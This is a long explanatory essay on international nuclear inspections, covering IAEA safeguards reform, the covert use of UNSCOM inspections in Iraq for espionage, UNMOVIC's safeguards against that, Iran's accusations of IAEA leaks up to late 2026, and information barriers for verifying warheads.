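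The first test came in North Korea. In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, but the IAEA's analysis showed that it had done so several times. The United States also supplied satellite images of two camouflaged buildings that looked like stores for nuclear waste. Blix asked for a special inspection, and in February 1993 the Board backed him after viewing the satellite photographs itself, which it had never done before. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The Security Council only invited it to comply. The IAEA now had good information but still could not enter the buildings.

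In 1992, inspectors in Iraq began sampling rivers, lakes and canals for signs of hidden nuclear plants. The IAEA later made environmental sampling, mostly with wipes, a regular part of safeguards. A few wipes in the right laboratories at Tuwaitha could have revealed the undeclared uranium work.

In 1993, the IAEA started Programme 93+2, a review of the whole safeguards system. The Board confirmed in 1995 that safeguards should check whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards*. In 1997 it approved the model for the Additional Protocol, on which the IAEA's broader conclusion now depends. A state that accepts the protocol must describe every building on a nuclear site. It must also declare the manufacture of centrifuge parts, even if no uranium is present. Inspectors already on the site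 can ask to see another building at two hours' notice.

The IAEA has said that if it had had this authority in 1991, Iraq could not have developed most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is probably right, but Iraq might have moved the work elsewhere. Tarmiya was not a declared nuclear site, so inspectors would still have needed a tip or a suspicious satellite image before going there. The protocol is also voluntary, and a government with a weapons program has a reason not to sign it.

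The IAEA also became more careful about how it described routine checks. After its wider inspections in Iraq ended in December 1998, its staff still returned to check the declared material. The IAEA reported at the time that Director General Mohamed ElBaradei had warned that these visits did not provide "the needed assurances that the Council seeks."

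## How UNSCOM inspections in Iraq were used for espionage

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometers, and then to monitor Iraqi industry so that Iraq could not rebuild them. UNSCOM also supported the IAEA's nuclear inspections in Iraq. An embargo stopped Iraq from selling its oil freely until it gave up the weapons.

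Iraq had lost a war and had none of the protections of managed access. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice, and Iraq could not reject a particular inspector. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, at first expected the job to be short and technical, because the embargo was costing Iraq about $30 million a day. In an oral history interview, Ekeus (2000) recalled visiting Iraq's main chemical weapons plant in May 1991 and seeing the remains of documents burned just before he arrived.

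The Security Council kept UNSCOM off the regular UN budget so that the General Assembly could not interfere. Voluntary contributions and frozen Iraqi assets funded it instead, and governments lent it most of its staff and paid their salaries. More than 7,000 inspectors served over seven years, according to Weiner (1999), in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country*. UNSCOM also needed people who could interpret aerial photographs or intercept radio traffic, and because the UN had none, they had to come from intelligence and military services.

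This need grew as Iraq became better at hiding things. After defecting in 1995, Hussein Kamel revealed that the Special Security Organization, which guarded Saddam Hussein, was also hiding the weapons. Anything UNSCOM learned about how Iraq moved and hid weapons might therefore help someone find and kill Saddam. In 1997, for example, inspectors at a food laboratory seized documents on the organization's "biological activity" and thought they had found a germ weapons program. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who led many of UNSCOM's surprise inspections, corrects this in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (2000). He concluded that the unit involved only tested Saddam's food and other things that he and senior officials came into contact with, which means the inspectors had learned something about how Iraq protected its president from poison.

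The United States was UNSCOM's main supplier of intelligence, and it wanted Saddam removed from power. The Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999), a summary of a talk by Ritter, records his complaint that in March 1997 the American secretary of state tied the end of sanctions to Saddam's removal.

### Intelligence lent to the inspectors

Accounts of spying through UNSCOM often conflate three activities. The least controversial was the open help from governments, which passed on tips and satellite photographs. The United States also leased UNSCOM a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance plane, which photographed Iraq once or twice a week. A photograph of a new ventilation system on a factory roof, for example, could give inspectors a reason to visit. An American flew the plane, formally under UNSCOM's command. UNSCOM told Iraq when and where the plane would enter the country but not what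 it would photograph.

Inspectors signed contracts promising never to tell their governments what they found, but some of the information leaked anyway. Ekeus said that during one inspection in 1991, American team leaders reported directly to Washington until he stopped them. In January 1999, a senior American official told journalists that the United States debriefed its inspectors afterward. The NZ Herald reported that Åke Sellström, a Swedish former inspector, told Swedish television that one colleague had copied too many documents and others had visited their embassies at night. He thought some had probably spied.

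UNSCOM's leaders also approved some intelligence sharing. Ritter was dissatisfied with the CIA's analysis of the U-2 photographs, so he took the photographs to Israel with Ekeus's permission. According to Frontline's television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (1999), the Israelis could tell him who worked in a building or what had gone in and out of it, and in return they saw American pictures of Iraq. In late 1995, an Israeli tip led UNSCOM's divers to missile guidance parts that Iraq had dumped in the Tigris. The trade helped the inspectors, but it also gave one of Iraq's enemies photographs from flights that Iraq had to accept under a UN mandate.

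### UNSCOM's own eavesdropping

In February 1996, as part of a campaign called Shake the Tree, UNSCOM began listening to the radios, mobile phones and walkie-talkies of the Iraqi units that hid weapons. Ritter's team would arrive at a site unannounced, the U-2 would photograph any sudden movements, and inspectors would follow the Iraqi radio traffic with commercial scanners that the United States had supplied. CIA paramilitary specialists helped plan the raids, and British, Israeli and American analysts interpreted the intercepts.

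UNSCOM's leaders knew about this and considered it part of their job. In *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch 1999), Ekeus and Ritter both said that the inspectors, not the United States, had been in charge of it. Ritter said that his team threw away anything it heard about Saddam's personal safety. That could keep the information out of UNSCOM's files, but the foreign analysts who had heard it would still know it.

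Ritter said this changed in 1998, the year after the Australian diplomat Richard Butler succeeded Ekeus. By his account, Washington pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw their help in March, took over the eavesdropping in April with Butler's approval, and had largely automated it by July. He said that by the time he resigned in August, the Americans had not once briefed UNSCOM on what they were hearing. Butler called the charge that he had handed the operation to the Americans "completely false." But Weiner also reported that in March UNSCOM had adopted an American system to which only a handful of Americans, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders had full access.

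Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports a third version, from American officials. They said they had given Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. This may be compatible with Ritter's complaint, since Butler and Duelfer may not have told him what they received. It also supports his larger point, because by this account the United States decided how much UNSCOM could learn from an operation UNSCOM had requested.

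### The antennas in the camera relays

Without UNSCOM's knowledge, the United States also ran its own spying operation inside the inspectors' equipment, as Gellman (1999) revealed in the *Washington Post* on 2 March. UNSCOM had video cameras at weapons plants and laboratories, and its monitoring eventually covered more than 300 sites. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations that boosted the signal.

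The American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the stations, some of them near important Iraqi military communications sites. Iraqi commanders spoke to their forces over microwave links, which send a narrow beam from one hilltop to the next. Aircraft and satellites have difficulty picking up such a beam, but a well-placed antenna on the ground can intercept it.

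Most of what the Americans heard was ordinary army business. One UNSCOM inspector said the commission had no interest in an Iraqi corps's troop rotation policy. A US official said Washington wanted access that did not depend on a multinational body, which might stop operating. The Americans therefore told neither Ekeus nor Butler. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA did notify Duelfer, so that UNSCOM's staff would not interfere. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. Ritter told Frontline that he once took suspicions about secret American activity to Duelfer, who warned him to stop investigating or risk trouble with the FBI.

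Gellman wrote that the infiltration lasted three years. The engineer who designed the relays was making "maintenance" visits with his team by September 1995, and the Americans abandoned the eavesdropping some time before UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998.

Ekeus at first could not believe the story. He said Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything that did not belong there. The objection was reasonable, but a host may fail to recognize a well-disguised antenna. The evidence for the operation is fairly strong. Gellman relied on documents as well as anonymous officials, and the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department all declined to repeat an earlier denial that the United States had put its agents on UN teams. By April, Ekeus was calling the operation "a fatal lack of judgment." Butler's associates reported him saying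 in private that he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers" if the story was true.

An Iranian agent in Baghdad had earlier reported encrypted transmissions from the UN headquarters and guessed that Americans were eavesdropping from there. Britain intercepted his message and asked the US National Security Agency for an explanation in May 1997, but did not get one.

### Did the inspections guide the bombing of December 1998?

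On 16 December 1998, the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, four days of air strikes on Iraq. According to the Arms Control Association, they had given the order three days earlier, expecting Butler to report that Iraq was not cooperating, and they fired about 415 cruise missiles and flew 650 sorties. In January 1999, the defense analyst William Arkin broke down the targets in the *Washington Post*, using Pentagon figures. The last column of the table compares those targets with what had interested the inspectors.

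| Category | Targets | Hit | Link with the inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command and control | 20 | 18 | Included the office of Abed Hamid Mahmoud, who ran the hiding of weapons, and the Ba'ath party headquarters, which Ritter had wanted to search |
| Security units | 18 | 18 | The Special Security Organization and Special Republican Guard, which UNSCOM had been tracking |
| Weapons industry | 12 | 12 | Missile plants under UNSCOM's cameras and a biological research center that UNSCOM suspected |
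| Republican Guard | 9 | 9 | UNSCOM was interested in its headquarters |
| Air defenses | 34 | 24 | None reported |
| Airfields | 6 | 5 | Two may have held drones for spreading germs |
| Oil installation near Basra | 1 | 1 | None reported |

*Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (Arkin, 1999) made the broadest claim, that the folders UNSCOM had compiled for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used. Arkin had communicated with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning, but he did not say which of them had told him this or publish a folder. He also pointed out that American aircraft had hit only two installations connected with Saddam's protection in 1991. In 1998 such sites made up a fifth of the target list, including some that the Americans had not known about in 1991.

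Ritter said, for example, that American briefers showed a photograph of Special Republican Guard barracks in Tikrit that nobody had known about until his team found them. The bombs had hit the places where the commander and Saddam's bodyguards slept, and Ritter thought only someone who had been inside could have known where those were.

Butler strongly doubted it. He told Frontline that the United States had a vast amount of information and that he would be surprised if the Pentagon had relied on one source for something so serious. Planners could still have used UNSCOM's information along with their own. Ritter's argument also has a gap, because he could not know what American satellites, spies or defectors had found out about the barracks. David Kay, the former inspector, did not think events had happened as Ritter described. Lynch, whose article helped start the controversy, wrote that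 it was unclear whether intelligence from the eavesdropping had guided the bombing.

The two sides could also have arrived at similar lists independently. The mission statement on the Pentagon's *Desert Fox* web page covered "military and security targets" that helped Iraq make, store or deliver banned weapons. By that reasoning, the units that hid weapons were targets for the same reason they interested inspectors. Butler's reports to the Security Council, some of them public, also named many of the missile plants.

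It still seems likely that information from the inspections reached the planners. The United States debriefed its inspectors and kept intercepts from UNSCOM's operation, and its planners had little reason to ignore either. In 2002, Ekeus accused Washington of trying to use the inspections to learn how Iraq's security services were organized and where Saddam was (BBC News, *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'*, 2002). He had left UNSCOM the year before the bombing, so his accusation is evidence of what the Americans wanted to know, but not of how they chose their targets. Nobody has shown that a particular strike depended on UNSCOM's information, or that UNSCOM's leaders supplied information for the bombing. Gellman did not connect the antennas in the camera relays with any target.

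### The end of UNSCOM

The inspectors left Iraq just before the bombing, and Iraq would not let UNSCOM return. The spying was one reason, but Iraq had obstructed inspectors since 1991, years before the antennas were hidden in relay stations. It banned UNSCOM's inspections in August 1998 and its monitoring in October, then briefly gave way in November. Another reason, according to Ritter, was that the United States and Britain had used Butler's report to justify the bombing before the Security Council could discuss it.

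The revelations of early 1999 made UNSCOM almost impossible to revive. For years, the United States had dismissed Iraq's claim that the inspectors were spies as propaganda, but now Iraq had a good case. Russia wanted to abolish UNSCOM, and in February Butler announced that he would not seek another term. Some of Ritter's colleagues blamed him for talking. Kay thought that Ritter had helped to end UNSCOM and had distracted people from Iraq's own behavior. Ritter said that he spoke only after officials leaked that the FBI was investigating him over his contacts with Israel. His disclosures hurt UNSCOM, but keeping quiet would have protected it only until someone else revealed what the Americans had done.

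### New rules for UNMOVIC

In March 1999, a panel of experts led by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim, and including Duelfer, proposed how inspections could resume. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) recommended that the UN employ inspectors directly wherever possible, buy monitoring equipment independently and use the monitoring system only for the purposes the Security Council had set. In December, the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), headed by Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA. China, France and Russia abstained from the vote.

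Blix's plan, United Nations (2000), tried to cut the ties to governments that had compromised UNSCOM. The UN would pay the staff, who could not take instructions from any government. Specialists who joined for a single inspection would also get UN contracts, and Blix had to approve any expert whom a government still paid. Governments could supply intelligence but not receive any in return, and only Blix and one office could accept it. The head of that office could share sensitive material only with people Blix had chosen.

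Under these rules, Ritter could not have traded photographs with Israel, and a government would have found it harder to send its own technicians to install equipment. But paying inspectors a UN salary did not guarantee their loyalty, since an intelligence officer could apply for the job. The plan also allowed UNMOVIC to tell governments what kinds of information it wanted, and asking about a building reveals that inspectors suspect it. UNMOVIC could still get equipment with governments' help, and the plan did not explain how to check a donated relay station for a hidden antenna.

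### How the rules worked in 2002 and 2003

At first, the new rules did not persuade Iraq, which called UNMOVIC a repackaged UNSCOM and refused to admit it for almost three years. In Aldouri (2002), *Letter dated 2 September 2002 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, Iraq's ambassador to the UN cited Ekeus's recent accusations as evidence of American spying. Two weeks later, Iraq agreed to let inspectors back in. By then the United States was threatening to invade, which probably influenced Iraq far more than UNMOVIC's staff rules did.

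Inspections resumed in November 2002. By late January 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out about 300 inspections at more than 230 sites, and Blix reported that Iraq had given access to every site, promptly in all but one case. Iraqi officials still accused the inspectors of asking the kind of questions an intelligence officer would ask. UNMOVIC also needed an American U-2 surveillance plane, and Iraq did not agree to guarantee its safety until February.

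No scandal like UNSCOM's has come to light at UNMOVIC, but this is only modest evidence that the rules prevented spying. UNMOVIC's inspectors were in Iraq for less than four months, and the antennas in UNSCOM's relays had stayed secret for much longer. The rules also covered UNMOVIC's own staff and files, but not what governments did from outside. In 2004, Blix said he suspected that the United States had bugged his office and home in New York, though he had no firm proof.

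The rules were meant to protect Iraq and UNMOVIC's reputation, but they could not make the US government accept the inspectors' findings. When the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, the inspectors had found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no sign of a revived nuclear program. *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, published by the Swedish research institute SIPRI, points out that the invaders' main claims about Iraq's weapons were false.

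## Iran's accusations that the IAEA leaked its secrets

Iran has long accused the IAEA of passing Iranian secrets to Iran's enemies. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that the United States secretly used UNSCOM to gather intelligence in Iraq. But Israel and the United States have attacked Iran twice since June 2025, and Iran now cites the danger of leaks as one reason for keeping inspectors away from its most sensitive uranium.

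### The killed scientists

Between 2010 and 2012, attackers killed four Iranian scientists and wounded a fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi. Iran blamed Israel, and in December 2010 Iran's intelligence minister claimed that the IAEA had sent spies among its inspectors. In January 2012, an Iranian diplomat told the UN Security Council that the killers had probably used the agency's interviews with scientists. That September, Abbasi, by then the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, told an IAEA conference that saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. He pointed out that someone had blown up the power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant in August, and that inspectors had asked for a surprise visit the next morning.

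Inspectors meet the people who run nuclear plants, so they could have identified some targets. But the killers had other ways to find names. Scientists publish papers and teach, and in 2007 the Security Council put Abbasi and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom the IAEA linked to weapons research, on a public sanctions list. The Council also disclosed in the list that the IAEA wanted to interview Fakhrizadeh, whom assassins killed in 2020.

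Iran revived the accusation in June 2025. TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran — intelligence source* relayed a claim by the Iranian news agency Fars that the IAEA had given Israel the names of scientists who were later assassinated. Fars cited "previous reports" rather than a new document, according to the text reposted by seemorerocks in *IAEA leaked to 'Israel' confidential communications with Iran*. In July, an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament said that Director General Rafael Grossi had shared the names, according to Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025). These accounts mention no document in which the IAEA supplied a name, so the accusation rests on opportunity and suspicious timing, which are not enough to show that inspectors exposed anyone.

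### The letters said to have reached Israel

On 7 June 2025, Iranian media announced that the country's agents had obtained a large archive of secret Israeli documents. Three days later, Fars quoted an intelligence source who said the archive proved that Iran's confidential letters to the IAEA had reached Israeli intelligence through secret channels. This accusation was easier to test, because Iran could have published one of the letters with markings that showed it came from an Israeli file.

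The three reports cited here on the documents that appeared on 12 June do not mention any Iranian letter to the IAEA. Iran International's *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion* (2025) describes a 2016 letter in which Merav Zafary-Odiz, Israel's ambassador to the IAEA, asked Grossi for a meeting. Grossi did not run the IAEA until 2019. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* explains that she wrote to him in his role as chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries control nuclear exports. Most of the other papers were her emails about an academic panel at the University of Washington, according to Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*. In one, she worried about sitting beside an academic who would discuss Israel's nuclear program while she had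 to ignore it.

Tasnim, a news agency close to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, nonetheless said the documents showed that Grossi had "fully implemented" Israel's orders. The Jerusalem Post found only public records of his visits to Israel and letters about routine consultations, and no evidence that he had stopped being neutral. Beni Sabti, a researcher at an Israeli security institute, called the release psychological warfare. Most of the published assessments came from Israeli commentators or from media hostile to Iran's government, neither of them disinterested. Amir Rashidi, a digital security specialist at the Miaan Group, an Iranian human rights organization, raised more technical objections. He said that Iran had released screenshots, which cannot be checked for hidden dates and file histories, that the pages had numbers in Persian-Arabic script, and that Iranian hackers had broken into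 academic email accounts before. His points raise doubts about where the documents came from, but the documents would not support the accusation even if all of them were genuine.

Grossi gave most of the IAEA's reply. On 9 June, he said that the information Iran had seized "seems to refer" to Israel's Soreq Nuclear Research Center, which the IAEA inspects, according to The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*. Later that month, the Iranian newspaper Kayhan accused him of working for Israel's Mossad intelligence agency and said that Iran should put him on trial and execute him if he entered the country. The Jerusalem Post noted that he had not directly answered that charge by about the end of June. In November, the Post reported, he called the claim that the IAEA had given Israel information for its attacks "lies" and said that the bombed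 sites were publicly known. His point about public knowledge is a good answer on the location of large plants, but it does not address the accusations about letters or names.

Iran's official complaints also differed from the stories in its media. The IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reproduces four letters that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, sent to Grossi between 13 and 22 June. Eslami accused Grossi of ignoring Iran's warnings, failing to condemn the attacks and making himself an accomplice. He did not mention leaked letters or scientists' names, although in the first letter he protested against the killing of scientists that same morning. An earlier letter of 11 June, which is not in the collection, may have mentioned them. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries*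 (2026) reports that Eslami later, in November 2026, accused Grossi of relaying information to Iran's enemies.

In September 2025, Iran published more material, including family photographs of Grossi at Disneyland and at birthday parties. Iran International reports that Iran claimed to have got them from Israeli intelligence. Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog* reports that Iran's intelligence minister said they showed that Israel had spied on the agency. Israel would have had less reason to spy on Grossi if he were already taking its orders. The new claim also suggests a more plausible route for a leak, in which Israel stole Iran's letters without help from anyone at the IAEA. Israel could also have stolen them in Tehran, as it did with Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. A genuine Iranian letter in an Israeli file would therefore prove that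 there was a leak, but not who was responsible.

### IAEA documents in Iranian hands

The IAEA made a similar accusation against Iran. Its report of 31 May 2025, which mainly covered the undeclared nuclear sites, also said Iran had collected and analyzed highly confidential agency documents. Iran replied with a 19-page analysis dated 3 June that complained of defamatory language, according to *Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. At a press conference on 9 June, Grossi said the collection went back a few years and the agency had established it "with all clarity." JNS quotes him calling such conduct incompatible with a spirit of cooperation.

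The IAEA did not publish the evidence, so outsiders cannot check this accusation either. But it is more specific about what was taken, and earlier reporting supports it. In 2022, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA papers in the mid-2000s and that officials had used them to prepare cover stories. A host that knows what inspectors suspect can tailor its answers, which makes false assurance more likely.

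The accusation also reflects badly on the IAEA's security. If Iran could get the agency's papers, Israel probably could have too.

### From the Board's finding to the second war

The table's dates up to June 2026 come mainly from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The later ones come from the agency's November report, in a Persian text published by the Iranian news site Tabnak.

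| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The IAEA's Board finds that Iran has not complied with its safeguards agreement |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel attacks Iran, and the United States bombs three nuclear sites on 22 June |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA |
| 9 September 2025 | Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agree in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections |
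| 20 November 2025 | The Board demands more information, and Iran terminates the Cairo agreement |
| 27 February 2026 | The IAEA names the Isfahan tunnels as a store of uranium enriched up to 60 percent |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack Iran again |
| 17 June 2026 | The American and Iranian presidents sign a memorandum, which Trump declares dead on 8 July |
| 9 September 2026 | The Board votes to report Iran to the Security Council |
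| 13 November 2026 | The IAEA reports that it still cannot rule out a diversion of uranium |

In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several places. It also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb.

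On the day of the finding, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day but canceled when Israel attacked. By the end of June, the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. Some inspections resumed at the end of August, before the Cairo agreement. By late February 2026, inspectors had visited every declared facility that had not been bombed, except a power plant in early construction that contained no nuclear material. They had not entered any of the bombed facilities.

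Those facilities mattered most. The IAEA estimated that just before the first attack Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. At 60 percent, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. By the IAEA's measure of 25 kilograms per bomb, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched the uranium further. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month.

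### The Isfahan report

The IAEA's report of 27 February 2026, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, says that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 percent. The IAEA had told Iran this in a letter on 6 February and asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran answered the same day that normal inspections were untenable.

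Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026), a Reuters story, says this was the first time the agency had confirmed the storage there. Reuters and the Associated Press both saw the restricted report the day it went out, one day before the attack began.

The timing does not show that the report guided the strikes. *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WTOP News, reports that both attackers had already bombed Isfahan in June 2025. Diplomats had told reporters that much of the most highly enriched uranium was in the tunnels, and anyone could buy satellite pictures of the traffic at the entrance. The United States had already gathered a large fleet of ships and aircraft in the region before the report came out.

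The choice of targets suggests the same thing. The damage the IAEA later described was to entrance buildings and other structures at Natanz, to a structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor, and to a heavy water plant at Khondab. Its June 2026 report mentions no new damage to the Isfahan tunnels. Boston 25 News' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* lists the attackers' other targets as command posts, air defenses, missile and drone sites, and airfields.

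The report could still have helped them. Inspectors had been checking this uranium before June 2025, so the IAEA's confirmation was more credible than a diplomat's remark and could have made a planner surer about the tunnels. How much surer depends on what American and Israeli intelligence already knew, which remains secret. But the report described where the uranium had been before June 2025. The trucks might have been moving it out, and the IAEA said it could no longer tell where it was.

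### Leaks, reports and grounds for attack

Iran's complaints cover three possible harms, which have different causes and call for different protections.

A secret leak might give the attackers a scientist's home address or the position of a guard post. Secrecy rules, background checks and limits on what inspectors carry away reduce the risk. UNSCOM's history shows the danger is real, but Iran has not published good evidence that the IAEA leaked Iranian secrets.

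A lawful report can also help an attacker choose targets. In November 2025, the Board asked Grossi to report the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium. The United States sits on the Board and on the Security Council, which received the same report, and Israel is a member of the IAEA. Both attackers were therefore entitled to read about Isfahan. The agency could reduce this danger by reporting how much uranium it has accounted for and keeping the location in its own files. But the Board also needs to judge whether thieves or a secret weapons program could get at the uranium, which is hard without knowing where it is.

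Officials' casual remarks can do similar damage. In his letter of 13 June, Eslami complained about Grossi's public remark that "very, very destructive force" would be needed to affect an Iranian facility. Grossi may have meant to warn that an attack would fail, but a military planner could also use the remark to help choose a bomb.

The third harm occurs when a government uses a finding as grounds for attack, which can happen even if no secret leaks. NDTV's *France, Germany, And UK Condemn 'Threats' Against UN Nuclear Watchdog Head* reports Iran's view that the Board's resolution of 12 June served as an "excuse" for the war that began the next day. Grossi replied that his warnings about Iran "could never be conceived as a justification" for war, as Stickings (2025) reported. But inspectors do not control how governments use their findings. The Jewish Press' editorial *Debunking Iran’s Most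 Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) gives Iran's uranium stock and its refusal to account for it as the reason for the air strikes.

The finding probably did not cause the first attack. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said afterward that he had ordered preparations in November 2024, and an operation on that scale takes far longer than a day to organize. The resolution may have made the attack easier to defend diplomatically. The same may be true of the February report, which Reuters thought Washington could use to argue that Iran was hiding something.

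Reporting less would not remove this harm. A government that wants to attack would quote a statement like "The agency cannot confirm that no uranium is missing," even though it reveals no location or design. A yes/no attestation would be at least as easy to use this way, because it leaves out the reasons for doubt. If an inspectorate withheld an unfavorable conclusion to prevent a war, its favorable conclusions would be worthless. Governments could instead agree in advance on what happens when inspectors reach an unfavorable conclusion or none at all, such as a fixed period for further access before anyone may impose a penalty. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce against a state as powerful as the United States.

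### Inspections under threat

After the second attack began, the IAEA again stopped its work in Iran. The memorandum of June 2026 briefly offered a way to resume it. Under its terms, a final agreement would decide what to do with the enriched uranium, with dilution on site under IAEA supervision as one method. According to NPR's *U.N. nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran*, Grossi said his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under the interim deal, while an Iranian diplomat insisted that they could come only after a final one. The memorandum collapsed before this disagreement was resolved.

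Iran then developed its argument that the normal rules do not fit a country under attack. In October it sent the IAEA a legal note on its safeguards obligations, and on 3 November it wrote that public threats by the American president had removed the conditions for normal inspections. In effect, it was asking for separate wartime rules. It promised to resume full inspections once conditions allowed. Grossi maintains that Iran may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, though he has offered to consider its security concerns when deciding how inspectors visit damaged sites. He told the Security Council in October that a revised Cairo agreement could help.

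The US State Department offered up to $20 million, and possibly relocation, for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran said this could tempt inspectors into "clandestine intelligence gathering," according to a Bloomberg story in The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Grossi replied on 12 November that his inspectors would make efforts to protect confidential information. Iran's concern is fair, because a reward that large gives inspectors an obvious motive to break the IAEA's secrecy rules, and Iran cannot check what they say after they go home.

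On 18 November, Iran's mission in Vienna added that information from inspectors could help others target its facilities. At the Board the next day, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming his country for the breakdown reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state television (Press TV (2026), *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*).

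Eslami set a further condition on 29 November, saying that the IAEA could not demand access to the bombed sites until it condemned the attacks on them. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* reports that he described the suspension as a wartime security measure unrelated to secrecy. The two sides are closer on condemning the attacks than they sound. On the first day of the 2025 war, Grossi told the Board that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility, and he cited resolutions that treat attacks on peaceful ones as violations of the UN Charter. Iran also wants him to condemn the attackers. Doing so would satisfy one of its complaints but would not make the uranium any safer from attack or theft.

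Iran's critics say that openness is its best protection. The record only partly supports this, since Israel attacked in June 2025 even though the IAEA had been inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily. But the IAEA's access was far from complete, because Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and questions about its undeclared sites were still open. The attack therefore shows that frequent inspections of declared sites did not protect Iran, but not whether full cooperation would have.

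Keeping inspectors out has not protected Iran either, and it has left the IAEA with nothing reassuring to report. By early December 2026, inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites, and since the second war began they had been able to inspect only the Bushehr power plant. The agency did not know where the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were, or another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. It also did not know the exact location of the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Tabnak pointed out that none of this proves Iran has diverted anything. But inspectors who return will have to reconstruct what happened to the uranium while they were away, and Ynet's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* reported in November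 2025 that this would be long and difficult.

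## Confirming nuclear warheads with a yes or a no

The IAEA's secrecy rules work only if inspectors keep quiet about what they have seen. Their discretion matters much less with an information barrier, which is equipment that measures a secret object and shows only an agreed result, such as a green or red light. Inspectors could learn that a sealed container holds weapon plutonium without seeing any data that would reveal the weapon's design. From 1996 to 2002, experts from the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked out how to do this in the Trilateral Initiative, which was unrelated to the failed biological agreement of 1992.

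### What the initiative set out to check

Both countries had more plutonium and highly enriched uranium than they needed after the Cold War. In 1993 the United States offered 12 tons of these materials for IAEA safeguards, but it could withdraw them at any time. The initiative was meant to make such offers permanent. It also had to cover material still in the shape of weapon parts, because converting it all into a harmless form first could take decades. But IAEA staff who examined a weapon part might learn its design, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed members to help other countries obtain the bomb.

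*The Trilateral Initiative* by Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, describes the options the negotiators considered. These ranged in ambition from accepting only material with no secret properties to following warheads from the moment they came off their missiles. The negotiators chose to accept objects with secret properties without checking whether they came from warheads. This made the inspectors' task much easier, because they had to confirm only that a container held a substantial amount of weapons-grade plutonium.

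They also had to decide how many containers to check. The working group thought a state might change the strategic balance by secretly taking back about 1 percent of the stock. If the host had put dummies in ten of a store's 1,000 containers, inspectors would need to measure about 260 chosen at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dummy.

### From radiation to a colored light

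According to *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001), the experts considered every possible measurement method and concluded that all of them could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They therefore decided to compare each measurement with an agreed, unclassified value and show inspectors only whether the object passed. They called each property tested this way an attribute.

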